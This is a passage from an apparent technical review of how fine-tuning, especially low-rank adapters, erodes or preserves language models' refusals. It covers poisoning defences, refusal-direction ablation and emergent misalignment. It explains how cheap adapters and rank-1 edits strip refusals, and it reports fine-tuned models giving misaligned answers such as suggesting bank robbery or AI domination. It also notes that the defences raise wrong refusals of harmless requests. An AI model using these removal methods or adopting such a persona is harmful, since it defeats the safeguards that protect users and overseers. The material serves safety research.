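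A simplified calculation shows the difference. Let q be the probability that the model refuses a harmful request, let w be the weight on rehearsed refusals, and let p be the share of the customer's data that consists of harmful requests with compliant answers. If the model can't tell the two sets of requests apart, its error on them is

−w ln q − p ln(1 − q)

On clean data, p is zero and the best value of q is 1 for any positive w, so even a little rehearsal is enough in the long run. On poisoned data, the best value is q = w / (w + p), which depends only on the ratio of w to p. With w = 1, the model would refuse 91% of the time at p = 0.1 and 77% of the time at p = 0.3.

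Real training stops well short of this balance point. Alssum and colleagues tested the simplest form of rehearsal, mixing refusals into the data, with twice as many poisoned examples as refusals. The formula gives an attack success of two-thirds, but the measured rate on maths was 5.8%. The conflict between harmful examples and refusals shows more clearly with longer training. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples with refusals mixed in. Attack success was 25% after 5 passes through the data, 36% after 10 and 65% after 20.

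The next table shows attack success in the Alssum experiment on Llama-2-7B after maths training, for increasing shares of poisoned data. Lisa is an existing defence that switches between the customer's data and safety data every few steps.

| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter only | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| Lisa | 0.0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
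| Learning without forgetting | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |

DER's attack success rises steadily with the poisoned share, as expected if the rehearsed refusals and the poisoned examples pull the model in opposite directions, but it stays low. On maths, DER cut attack success from about 80% to 7.1% on Mistral and 4.0% on Gemma. Learning without forgetting collapses. Judging by its formula, this is because its penalty applies to the customer's prompts, so on a poisoned example the penalty pulls towards the old refusal while the training label pulls towards compliance. Its figures at 10% poisoning also look doubtful, because on all three tasks they match the clean-data figures in the earlier table to the decimal, which would be unlikely for separate runs.

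A-GEM did well on clean data but reached 16.6% on maths, 15.0% on sentiment and 6.8% on code with 10% poisoned data. It only blocks updates that would increase the error on stored refusals. Once small steps have done some damage, A-GEM does nothing to push the model back, whereas DER's penalty grows as the scores drift.

The safer models also refused more harmless requests. After training on poisoned data, DER's models refused 9–16% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and Lisa's refused 9–24%, compared with about 1% for the plain adapter. The tables omit the rate for the safety-trained model before it was trained on the customer's data, so some of DER's refusals may predate that training.

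These methods always settle the conflict in favour of the older behaviour. That is the right choice for a provider whose customer has slipped in harmful examples. But a model that keeps learning for years may also need to change its refusals for good reasons, such as when the developer decides that security professionals should get fuller answers. Old refusals in the store would then hinder the change until someone replaced them.

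### Knowing in advance what to protect

Zhang, Ma and colleagues keep only one example in the store, a question about bypassing safety checks with a short refusal. At each training step they compute this example's gradient. If the customer's gradient conflicts with it, they remove the conflicting part of the customer's gradient along about ten directions in each block of weights. After five passes through 100 harmful examples, attack success on Llama-3.1-8B was 1.9% with the method and 95.5% without it. After ordinary maths training, the model scored 84.7% with the method and 84.9% without it.

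One example can protect many kinds of refusal because they seem to depend on the same few directions. A general example worked across categories of harm, but an example about a specific harm, such as cracking a wifi password, did not always protect refusals in other categories. The method's guarantee assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, so it has the same gap noted for SafeAnchor's projection.

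Training Mistral on maths with this method cut the attack success rate from 23.6% in the released model to 1.8%. Zhang, Ma and colleagues explain that the method lets through updates that happen to agree with the safety gradient, and these strengthen refusals. Their main results don't cover harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it is unclear whether Mistral got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuses more often.

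GuardSpace, from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, makes the dependence on known examples explicit. It runs a public list of harmful prompts through the model, records the inputs x to each layer, and builds a matrix P that turns all of those inputs into zero. The layer then computes

output = (W′ + BAP)x

where W′ is frozen. Suppose every recorded input has zero as its third number, as in (3, 5, 0). P keeps only the third number, so the adapter adds nothing for these prompts, however training changes A and B. A new harmful request with the input (3, 5, 0.5) gets through P as (0, 0, 0.5), and the adapter can change the reply. On Llama-2-7B-Chat after maths training, GuardSpace had a harmful score of 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for the best earlier method, so protection extends some way beyond the listed prompts.

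The main uncertainty for all these methods is how far their protection extends. Fang and colleagues prove that their generated data can stand in for the original safety data if the requests resemble the original requests and the model answers them as the original data did. They call the difference in requests minimal, but on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 their requests scored 0.46 against OLMo 2's originals, which is better than the 0.29 average for public datasets but far from a match. Their 38 topics, from terrorism to copyright, are all kinds of request to refuse. Flattering users and lying under pressure are tendencies rather than topics, so a store built from such a list contains no examples of the model resisting them. Narrow training that amplifies a harmful persona could change those tendencies without contradicting any stored refusal.

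The methods also work whether or not the protected behaviour is good, so a developer who stored examples of a bad habit would protect that habit just as well. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of projection in reverse. It treats general ability as the old task and removes the part of each safety update that would damage that ability.

Bach and colleagues choose training examples by the size of their gradients, which avoids the need for a list but assumes that harmful changes produce large gradients. A compliant answer to a harmful request usually should, since a safety-trained model assigns it a low probability. Flattery may not, because a chat model is already likely to write it.

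## Small adapters that remove refusals

Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals as a side effect. Training an adapter on harmful examples can remove nearly all of them, even with every core weight frozen. The adapter needs only a small fraction as many parameters as the model, because a few trained parameters can affect any number of replies.

### What a single direction can reach

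With a for the adapter's single row and b for its single column, a layer with a rank-1 adapter computes

output = Wx + (a · x)b

Since a · x is a single number, b sets the direction the output moves, and a sets how far it moves for each input.

A harmless example is the formality of a model's replies. In this example, the layer's input has three numbers. The first is 1 whenever the model is writing a reply, the second measures how much the text concerns food, and the third measures how much it concerns chess. The output has two numbers, the second of which represents formality, and b = (0, 2). The table compares two choices of a.

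| Request | x | Change in formality with a = (1, 0, 0) | Change in formality with a = (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | (1, 2, 0) | +2 | 0 |
| Birthday message | (1, 0.5, 0) | +2 | 0 |
| Tax question | (1, 0, 0) | +2 | 0 |
| Chess opening | (1, 0, 2) | +2 | +4 |

Both adapters have five numbers, with the same b and a vectors of equal length. The adapter with a = (1, 0, 0) makes every reply more formal, while the one with a = (0, 0, 1) does this only to replies about chess. A large update can also have a narrow effect. Full fine-tuning could change all one million weights of a 1,000 by 1,000 layer without affecting replies on other topics, provided the change responded only to chess.

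The value of a depends on the training data. In plain gradient descent, each example moves a by a multiple of that example's x. Suppose all the examples are about chess, with x = (1, 0, 2), and the moves add up to a = (0.2, 0, 0.4), ignoring the random values that a starts with. On chess, a · x is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, so formality rises by 2. On the other three requests, a · x is 0.2, so formality rises by 0.4, a fifth as much, although the data contained nothing about soup or tax. Replay limits this spread by including examples of other replies in their old style, which push the first number of a back towards zero.

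### Undoing the safety training of Llama 2-Chat

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed early on that small adapters could remove refusals from a large model. The researchers spent less than $200 training adapters for Meta's Llama 2-Chat models on synthetic harmful requests with compliant answers. On their own set of 783 questions in seven categories of misuse, the released 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 (95%), and the same model with the adapter refused 5 (0.6%).

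General ability did not suffer. The model's score went from 62% to 63% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The loss of refusals also extended to copyright, a subject that the training examples did not cover. The set had 103 further questions on this subject, and the adapted model refused only about 12 of them.

These figures are counts of refusals, mostly found by searching for stock phrases, and do not measure how useful or dangerous the answers were. The test also involved deliberate misuse, not ordinary learning that goes wrong, but freezing the core weights did nothing to stop that misuse. Lermen and colleagues hoped that future models might at least come with a guarantee against adapters up to a certain rank.

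### One direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation for why refusals are so easy to remove. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless instructions. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones to get a direction r. When they erased the component of every activation along r, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added r instead, the models refused harmless ones. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

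Erasing a direction is also a rank-1 change to the weights. With r scaled to length 1,

new W = W − r(rᵀW)

This edit has the form of the toy adapter, with b = −r and a = Wᵀr, so a · x equals r · (Wx). It removes only the part of an output that lies along the refusal direction r. Suppose r = (0, 0, 1). An output of (1, 2, 5) on a harmful request becomes (1, 2, 0), while an output of (3, 1, 0.1) on a recipe hardly changes, becoming (3, 1, 0). Here a selects for a behaviour, refusal, rather than a subject, so the edit affects every kind of refusal that uses r.

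Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Qwen 7B answered 79.2% of them, up from 7.0% before the edit. Llama-2 7B answered 22.6% with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 79.9% without it, so some of its refusals evidently depended on more than the erased direction. Scores on general knowledge, science and maths mostly stayed within the margin of error, but TruthfulQA scores consistently fell, by 1.0 to 3.5 points on the largest model of each family. Many TruthfulQA questions, such as those on stereotypes and conspiracy theories, are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so a change in refusals may affect scores on this test of truthfulness.

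The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of adding or removing r. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that r could represent "harm" or "danger" instead. The method is still in use, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts such a direction at each layer of the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Several directions with similar effects

Later work found that r is one of many directions that control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of comparing averages. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that removing it make the model answer harmful requests while leaving harmless ones alone. They found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination

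r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which the b's are at right angles and no λ is negative. Cones with up to five dimensions worked in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, though the weakest directions in a cone did worse as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones.

Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Removing one weakened the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions whose strength in the activations stays the same when another is removed, and again found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together suppressed refusals better than removing the single difference-of-averages direction. All the searches used the same target replies, so they may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

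Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, requests too vague to answer and requests that treat the model as a person with a body. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Adding any of them still had almost the same effect. It increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal. Removing the safety direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests but left about 30–50% of the refusals of vague or impossible requests.

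Models also seem to represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a 2025 experiment in which Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal just after it. Some prompts that suppressed refusal left the harmfulness signal in place. If adapters that remove refusals also leave it in place, a monitor could still detect harmful requests that the model has stopped refusing.

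These results mean that refusals are harder to protect than if they depended on a single direction. An adapter can weaken refusals by pushing activations along any of several directions, so a developer who guards only one leaves the others open. There are still very few of these directions compared with the thousands of dimensions of a model's activations, so a low-rank adapter can affect them.

### Harmful and harmless data on newer models

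Newer chat models trained on harmful data lose their refusals as completely as Llama 2 did. Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 harmful examples, and all three answered every harmful test request after 20 passes through the data. After five passes, Llama-3.1-8B answered more than 95% of these requests, and its MMLU score had fallen only from 68.5% to 68.1%.

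Existing defences slowed the loss of refusals but did not stop it. The strongest one in that comparison, DeepAlign, limits how far training can change the first few tokens of a reply. With DeepAlign, the attack success rate on Llama was 4.6% after 5 passes, 10.8% after 10 and 26.4% after 20.

With harmless data, the losses are smaller and much less consistent. In *ASCENT*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained rank-32 adapters on conversation summaries, news topics, school maths and science questions. Attack success on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 24.0% to between 29.0% and 39.0%, depending on the task. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, it rose from 25.5% to between 29.5% and 33.0%. These increases of 4 to 15 percentage points are far smaller than the loss Alssum and colleagues measured on Llama-2-7B after maths training.

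The rate at which Llama-3.1-8B answered harmful requests before any training also differed, at 24% in this experiment, 5.1% in the one by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, and 1.5% in the one by Zhang, Ma and colleagues. Each team used its own requests and judge, so absolute rates from different papers are not comparable. The rise within each experiment is more informative. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the same set of maths problems raised attack success by 5 points in the Qi experiment and by 6 points, after five passes, in the Zhang experiment.

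Zhang, Ma and colleagues also investigated why harmless data interfere with refusals. They computed the gradients for a safety example, for maths and for code, and split each into directions ranked by strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten strongest directions accounted for 85% of the squared strength of the safety gradient, compared with 45% for maths and 35% for code. The maths and code gradients also pointed against the safety gradient more often than with it. A harmless update therefore tends to move the weights slightly the wrong way along the few directions that matter most for refusals, and these small movements add up over many updates.

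### How small an adapter is enough

Alssum and colleagues raised attack success to 66% with a rank-8 adapter trained without any harmful data. The rank-1 edit by Arditi and colleagues is even smaller, but they calculated it directly instead of training it, and it changes many matrices at once. Few experiments have tested whether a chat model's refusals survive training with adapters below rank 8, so the lowest rank that can remove refusals is unknown.

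A rank of 8 is also less restrictive than it sounds, because it applies to each matrix separately. In *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the adapters for Llama-2-7B-Chat covered two attention matrices in each of the 32 layers, which gives 64 matrices and 512 pairs of a and b. Together these pairs hold about 4.2 million numbers, or 0.06% of the model. The kind of guarantee Lermen and colleagues hoped for would have to limit the combined effect of all these pairs, and even a rank-1 limit would permit an edit like the one that erases r.

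Evidence on whether a lower rank protects safety is mixed. *SPQR* (2025) compared ranks 4, 8 and 16 after training on harmless data and found that higher ranks lost more safety. Its models have cross-attention layers, so they are probably image generators, and the result may not carry over to refusals in chat. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Adapters left the model less safe on the same data, but when the researchers removed the harmful examples, the two methods were about equally safe. They attribute this gap to adapters learning more efficiently from a small number of examples, including harmful ones.

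Small adapters can also add refusals. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) uses adapters to train reasoning models on refusals, because full fine-tuning on the same material damages their reasoning. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), the rank of such a safety adapter made only a slight difference, and very large ranks reduced the safety gain. If a few directions control refusal, a small adapter should be able to push a model along them toward refusing as well as away from it.

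### Choosing settings that keep refusals

Some of the reported damage comes from how long and how hard the developer trains the model. When Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless code, attack success rose from 1.5% to 28.5% after 5 passes through the data, 36.4% after 10 and 45.0% after 20. After the same numbers of passes on maths, it was 7.6%, 9.4% and 14.5%. Stopping early therefore preserves more refusals, but task accuracy was still improving while safety fell.

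Vishnubhotla and colleagues provide the best evidence that harmless training can leave refusals nearly intact. With settings chosen for learning the task well, Llama-3.1-8B stayed about as safe as it was before training. A high learning rate may be one reason models lost refusals in other experiments, since it made adapters forget more in the Shuttleworth experiment, which did not test refusals. Careful settings do not protect refusals when the training data contain harmful examples, because learning the task well then means learning to comply with harmful requests.

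### Keeping adapters away from refusals

Other methods restrict which a and b an adapter can use. GuardSpace restricts a so that the adapter does not respond to known harmful prompts. It also starts the adapter from the parts of W that contribute least to processing those prompts and freezes the rest of W. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that, over three tasks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, GuardSpace had an average harmful score of 2.4%, against 8.1% for the best earlier method, and slightly higher task accuracy.

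SaLoRA, which Li, Si and colleagues published in 2025, restricts b. As Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe it, the method projects the adapter's addition to a layer's output into directions perpendicular to the original safety features. If those features all lay along the third output number, SaLoRA would set the third number in every b to zero. The adapter could still change the layer's output for a harmful request, but it could not change the numbers on which the refusal depends, at least in that layer.

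Safe LoRA needs no safety examples. Hsu and colleagues take the weights of the released chat model and subtract those of the base model from which it came:

V = W_chat − W_base

They treat V as a record of safety training. After someone trains an adapter, Safe LoRA projects its update onto the directions in V, but only in the layers where the update and its projection differ most. On Llama-2-7B-Chat this meant about 11% of layers, and on Llama-3-8B up to 35%. Hsu and colleagues also tried a faster formula,

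C = VVᵀ / (overall size of V)

and multiplied the update by C. This does more than project, because it rescales each direction by the square of its strength in V. Suppose V has a strength of 2 along one output direction and 0.1 along another. Its overall size is about 2, so C multiplies an update along the strong direction by 2 and one along the weak direction by 0.005. After training on purely harmful data, the model scored 1.06 for harmfulness with the fast formula and 1.18 with the exact projection, on a scale where 1 is safest and 5 most harmful.

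V is a rough guide to safety, because a base model learns to hold conversations as well as to refuse when it is trained into a chat model. *CSULoRA* (2026), a later method that also corrects adapters after training, warns that a safety subspace estimated this way may be noisy, incomplete or mixed up with other learning. The projection also ignores sign. An update equal to −V would exactly undo the safety training, but the exact projection would leave it unchanged because it lies entirely within the directions of V. An adapter can only approximate such an update, and the test results suggest that most harmful updates do not resemble −V. But if fine-tuning tends to return a model to its pretrained behaviour, as Bach and colleagues argue, −V is the direction that matters most.

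Qi and colleagues retested these methods on newer models with harmless data. The table gives attack success, averaged over their four tasks.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 24.0% | 25.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 33.5% | 30.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 29.0% | 28.1% |
| SaLoRA | 32.1% | 28.4% |
| GuardSpace | 30.3% | 27.5% |
| ASCENT | 6.6% | 8.9% |

Safe LoRA recovered about half of the lost safety on both Qwen3 and Llama. SaLoRA recovered about half on Qwen3 but only a seventh on Llama. Qi and colleagues ran these comparisons to promote their own method, ASCENT, so independent tests could show better results for the competing methods.

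ASCENT estimates which directions in the weights most affect the safety of the model's replies to harmful prompts, then checks whether each training update's movement along them improves or reduces safety. It leaves helpful movements unchanged and divides harmful ones by 1 + λw², where w is the importance of the direction and λ is the strength of protection. With w = 0.8 and λ = 10, a harmful movement of −2 becomes −0.27.

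The important directions also shift during training, which is a weakness of any method that fixes them beforehand. Qi and colleagues re-estimated them every 16 steps, and when they waited 24 steps, attack success rose by 3.6 to 4.7 points. At each re-estimate, ASCENT also adds an update that makes the model safer, so its low attack success rates reflect new refusals as well as preserved ones. The main results do not count harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. That count is worth checking, because an attack success rate so far below the released model's could mean that the model refuses too much.

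## Rank-one adapters that make a model broadly misaligned

Training on narrow harmful data can change a model's answers to harmless questions on subjects the data never mentioned. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and a rank-1 adapter is enough to cause it. In the most detailed comparison of update sizes so far, smaller adapters caused more of it than larger ones, and full fine-tuning on the same data caused almost none.

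### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Betley, Tan and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment pointing it out. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes gave misogynistic answers or argued that AI should dominate humans. Training on secure answers to the same requests did not have this effect. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, put the original rate of misaligned answers at roughly 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

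Training on many subjects besides code can also make a model broadly misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. When a user needed cash quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

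Most experiments measure the effect with eight open questions, each asked many times. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers as a share of coherent answers, while Drake and Eberstadt mostly used all answers, which gives lower rates. For example, if 30 of 800 answers are misaligned and 200 are incoherent, the rate is 5% of coherent answers but 3.75% of all answers.

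Refusal tests, which most adapter experiments rely on, can miss emergent misalignment entirely. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also gave their misaligned models a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong signal. They concluded that emergent misalignment mainly makes a model give harmful answers to harmless questions and has little effect on how it responds to harmful ones.

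### How small the adapter can be

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the simplest setting that produces the effect. They trained open models as small as half a billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the results, a 14-billion-parameter model could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. The smallest update Turner, Soligo and colleagues tried was a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix.

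Such an adapter can push the layer's output along only one line, but the low rank puts no limit on how far. In practice, developers multiply the adapter's output by a fixed scaling factor:

output = Wx + s × (a · x)b

Rao and colleagues rebuilt the rank-1 setting on Qwen2.5-14B with a scaling factor of 256, as in the earlier work. With a factor this large, even a single direction can change an activation substantially.

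In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked whether different misaligned models had changed in the same way. They subtracted the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones, the method Arditi and colleagues used to find a refusal direction. Adding this difference to an aligned model's activations made the model misaligned. Removing it from several misaligned models that had been trained differently made all of them more aligned. They also found separate directions for particular kinds of misbehaviour. In a model with several rank-1 adapters, different adapters seemed to specialise in different kinds.

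Rao and colleagues reproduced the misbehaviour but not all of the changes inside the adapter that Turner and colleagues had reported. Turner and colleagues had reported that the adapter's direction turned sharply during training, at about the point when misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn, near step 200, but it did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. In later rounds of training, the adapter's direction wavered whether the model was getting better or worse. A developer therefore could not rely on a sudden turn in the adapter's direction as a warning of misalignment.

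### Finding a persona direction

Wang and colleagues searched for the internal change with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 2.1 million directions, learned from GPT-4o's activations on ordinary pretraining text. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after training on bad data, and kept the 1,000 directions whose strength rose most. They then tested whether adding each direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and whether subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations reduced it.

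Ten directions passed both tests. The most effective, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona, is most active on text that quotes morally dubious characters, and is also active on prompts that use role-play to talk a model out of its rules. Several of the others respond to sarcasm and satire. The rise in the toxic persona's activity separated every misaligned model the team examined from every aligned one.

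One proposed explanation for the broad effect begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to write in the voices of many characters. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad car advice, so training on bad car advice can reduce the model's error by strengthening that character. The character's other habits then appear in answers about money or politics.

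In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues used a simpler method to find such directions. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait. At each layer, it computes the same kind of difference as Soligo and colleagues did, subtracting the average activation for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it. The result is a vector v, and the method keeps the layer where adding v changes behaviour most. For example, if activations had two numbers and the averages were (3, 6) with the trait and (2, 2) without it, v would be (1, 4). Subtracting half of v from an activation of (3, 6) gives (2.5, 4), which is closer to the average without the trait.

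The direction v can also be used to check whether fine-tuning moved the model towards the trait. If fine-tuning changes the average activation by Δ, the cosine between Δ and v is positive for movement towards the trait and negative for movement away from it. For example, if v is (1, 4), the cosine is about +0.65 when Δ is (2, 1) and about −0.22 when Δ is (2, −1).

This measurement can give a warning before the answers change. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures of good and bad data, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the toxic persona had already strengthened at 5% bad data. They also found that about 120 examples of secure code brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal.

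Rao and colleagues give a reason to be careful about quick recoveries. In their first experiment, 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to realign the model, and later bad advice failed to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

### Higher rank, less misalignment

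Drake and Eberstadt tested how the size of the update affects the result. They trained the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code from Betley and colleagues, comparing a rank-32 adapter on every linear layer with full fine-tuning for each version. Both methods made one pass through the data, and full fine-tuning used twice the learning rate. They then scored 800 answers to the eight questions, none of which is about code.

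The chat model gave misaligned answers 3.41% of the time with the adapter and 0.34% with full fine-tuning. For the base model, the rates were 1.84% and 0.06%. These rates are low, but full fine-tuning stayed close to zero in four further training runs. Changing its learning rate and training for up to three passes never raised misalignment above 1.6% of coherent prose answers.

A model trained on code may answer ordinary questions with code, which would hide misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt checked for this in a version of Qwen built for coding. They prompted the fully fine-tuned model to reason in words first, which raised the share of prose answers from 26% to about 90%. At most 1.8% of the coherent ones were misaligned.

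They then varied the adapter's rank. The last column shows the cosine between the model's movement and the persona direction, and the bottom row comes from the main comparison.

| Update | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Coherent answers | Cosine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% | +0.17 |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% | – |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% | +0.11 |
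| Rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | – | – | −0.10 |

Each rank had only one training run. Rank 32 gave 5.1% here, 3.4% in the main comparison and 4.75% in a later experiment, so the differences between neighbouring ranks could be partly chance. The gap between rank 1 and rank 64, about 83 misaligned answers against 10, is too large to be sampling error, although another training run at either rank might have given a different result.

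The pattern did not appear in smaller models. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, misalignment from insecure code was about 2% or less at every rank. The pattern may not appear in other model families either. Google's Gemma-2-27B learned to write insecure code, but only 1.7% of its answers were misaligned, against 0.5% for the control, a difference that could be due to chance.

Drake and Eberstadt also measured how far each model had moved from the chat version back towards the base version. All four chat models, trained on secure or insecure code by either method, moved a long way in that direction (cosines of −0.75 to −0.80). Only the adapter trained on insecure code moved towards the persona. So this reversion, which Bach and colleagues blame for lost refusals, did not produce broad misalignment by itself. The eight questions do not test refusals, so the models that looked safe here could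 still have lost some refusals.

### Why a small update might adopt a persona

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the pattern to how much the update can learn. Learning to write particular security flaws takes many specific changes. The model already has a malicious persona that makes all of those flaws somewhat more likely, so a small update can reduce the error by strengthening that persona. A larger update can learn the flaws directly.

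Suppose the data contain four kinds of flaw. A direction dedicated to one kind reduces the error by 10 and does nothing for the other three. The persona direction reduces the error by 3 for each kind that has no dedicated direction. If an update has only one direction, the persona direction is best, because it reduces the error by 12 instead of 10. With two directions, two dedicated ones reduce the error by 20, while one dedicated direction and the persona direction reduce it by 10 + 9 = 19. With four dedicated directions, adding the persona direction would not reduce the error further.

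Several experiments support this account. At eight points during full fine-tuning, at most 0.75% of answers were misaligned, so the model did not adopt the persona early and drop it later. Drake and Eberstadt added a penalty that kept every weight close to its starting value. With this penalty, the model no longer wrote insecure code, and misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%. A small update to all the weights therefore did not have the adapter's effect, which suggests that the number of directions available to the update mattered more than its size.

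They also measured how the training error changes as the activations move towards the persona. Before training, the slope on insecure code was −0.52, so moving towards the persona reduced the error, while the slope for a random direction was about zero. After full fine-tuning, the persona slope was only −0.004. The control weakens this evidence, because the slope on secure code was −0.37 before training, yet adapters trained on secure code hardly moved towards the persona. Most of the shortcut was therefore available in data that did not cause misalignment.

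The persona affects behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt took the direction from one trained model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. Across three training runs, this made 2.8% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. They left out a fourth run because it produced only one misaligned answer, too few to calculate a direction.

However, the persona direction differs between kinds of bad data. After correcting for activations varying much more along some directions than others, the directions for insecure code and bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.27. The cosines for the other pairs among code, medicine, finance and sport were between 0.03 and 0.12. Drake and Eberstadt also tested a model misaligned by bad medical advice. Removing the model's own persona direction lowered its misalignment rate from 21% to 10%, but removing the direction found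 with insecure code did not lower it. A monitor built from one kind of bad data could therefore miss a shift caused by another.

### Bad medical advice spreads under full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning avoided the problem only when the training data was insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt trained the same 32-billion-parameter models on the three advice datasets from Turner and colleagues, and had a judge rate how openly harmful each was.

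| Training data | Rated harmfulness | Misaligned after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53 | 13.9% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 66 | 6.4% |

Training on good medical advice left the misalignment rate at about 1%. The most openly harmful dataset caused less than a third as much misalignment as the harmful medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt propose that misalignment depends on how close the natural way of learning the data is to general misbehaviour. In their view, giving harmful medical advice is a form of mistreating the user, so a model that learns it becomes misaligned whatever the update's capacity. They describe this closeness as the intuition behind their account, and they could not measure it well in the model's activations.

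GPT-4o is another exception. Wang and colleagues misaligned it by full fine-tuning on insecure code, which had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-32B. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may lie closer to general misbehaviour in GPT-4o, but they could not check this. A developer therefore cannot assume from the Qwen result that full fine-tuning will be safe on a new model.

In the medical case, narrowing the update also has the opposite effect. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest few directions of the full medical update, the model was less misaligned, and the misalignment rate rose steadily as they restored more directions. But trimming a finished update differs from training a small one, and they did not train a low-rank adapter on the medical data at this size. Under their account, such an adapter would also spread misalignment, which fits the high rates that Turner and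 colleagues found with advice data.

Drake and Eberstadt tried to prevent misalignment by pushing a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona while it learned bad medical advice by full fine-tuning, but this raised the misalignment rate from 24.2% to 49.7%. The increase was 23 to 27 percentage points in each of three training runs, while pushing the model along random directions gave rates of 15.5–19.4%.

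Suppose learning the medical data requires a level of +3 along the persona direction. If the developer subtracts 2 throughout training, the weights must supply +5 to reach +3, and the model is left at +5 when the subtraction stops. If the developer adds 2 instead, the weights must supply only +1. Chen, Arditi and colleagues prevent unwanted traits by adding the persona vector during training and leaving it out afterwards.

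### Preventing the shift during training

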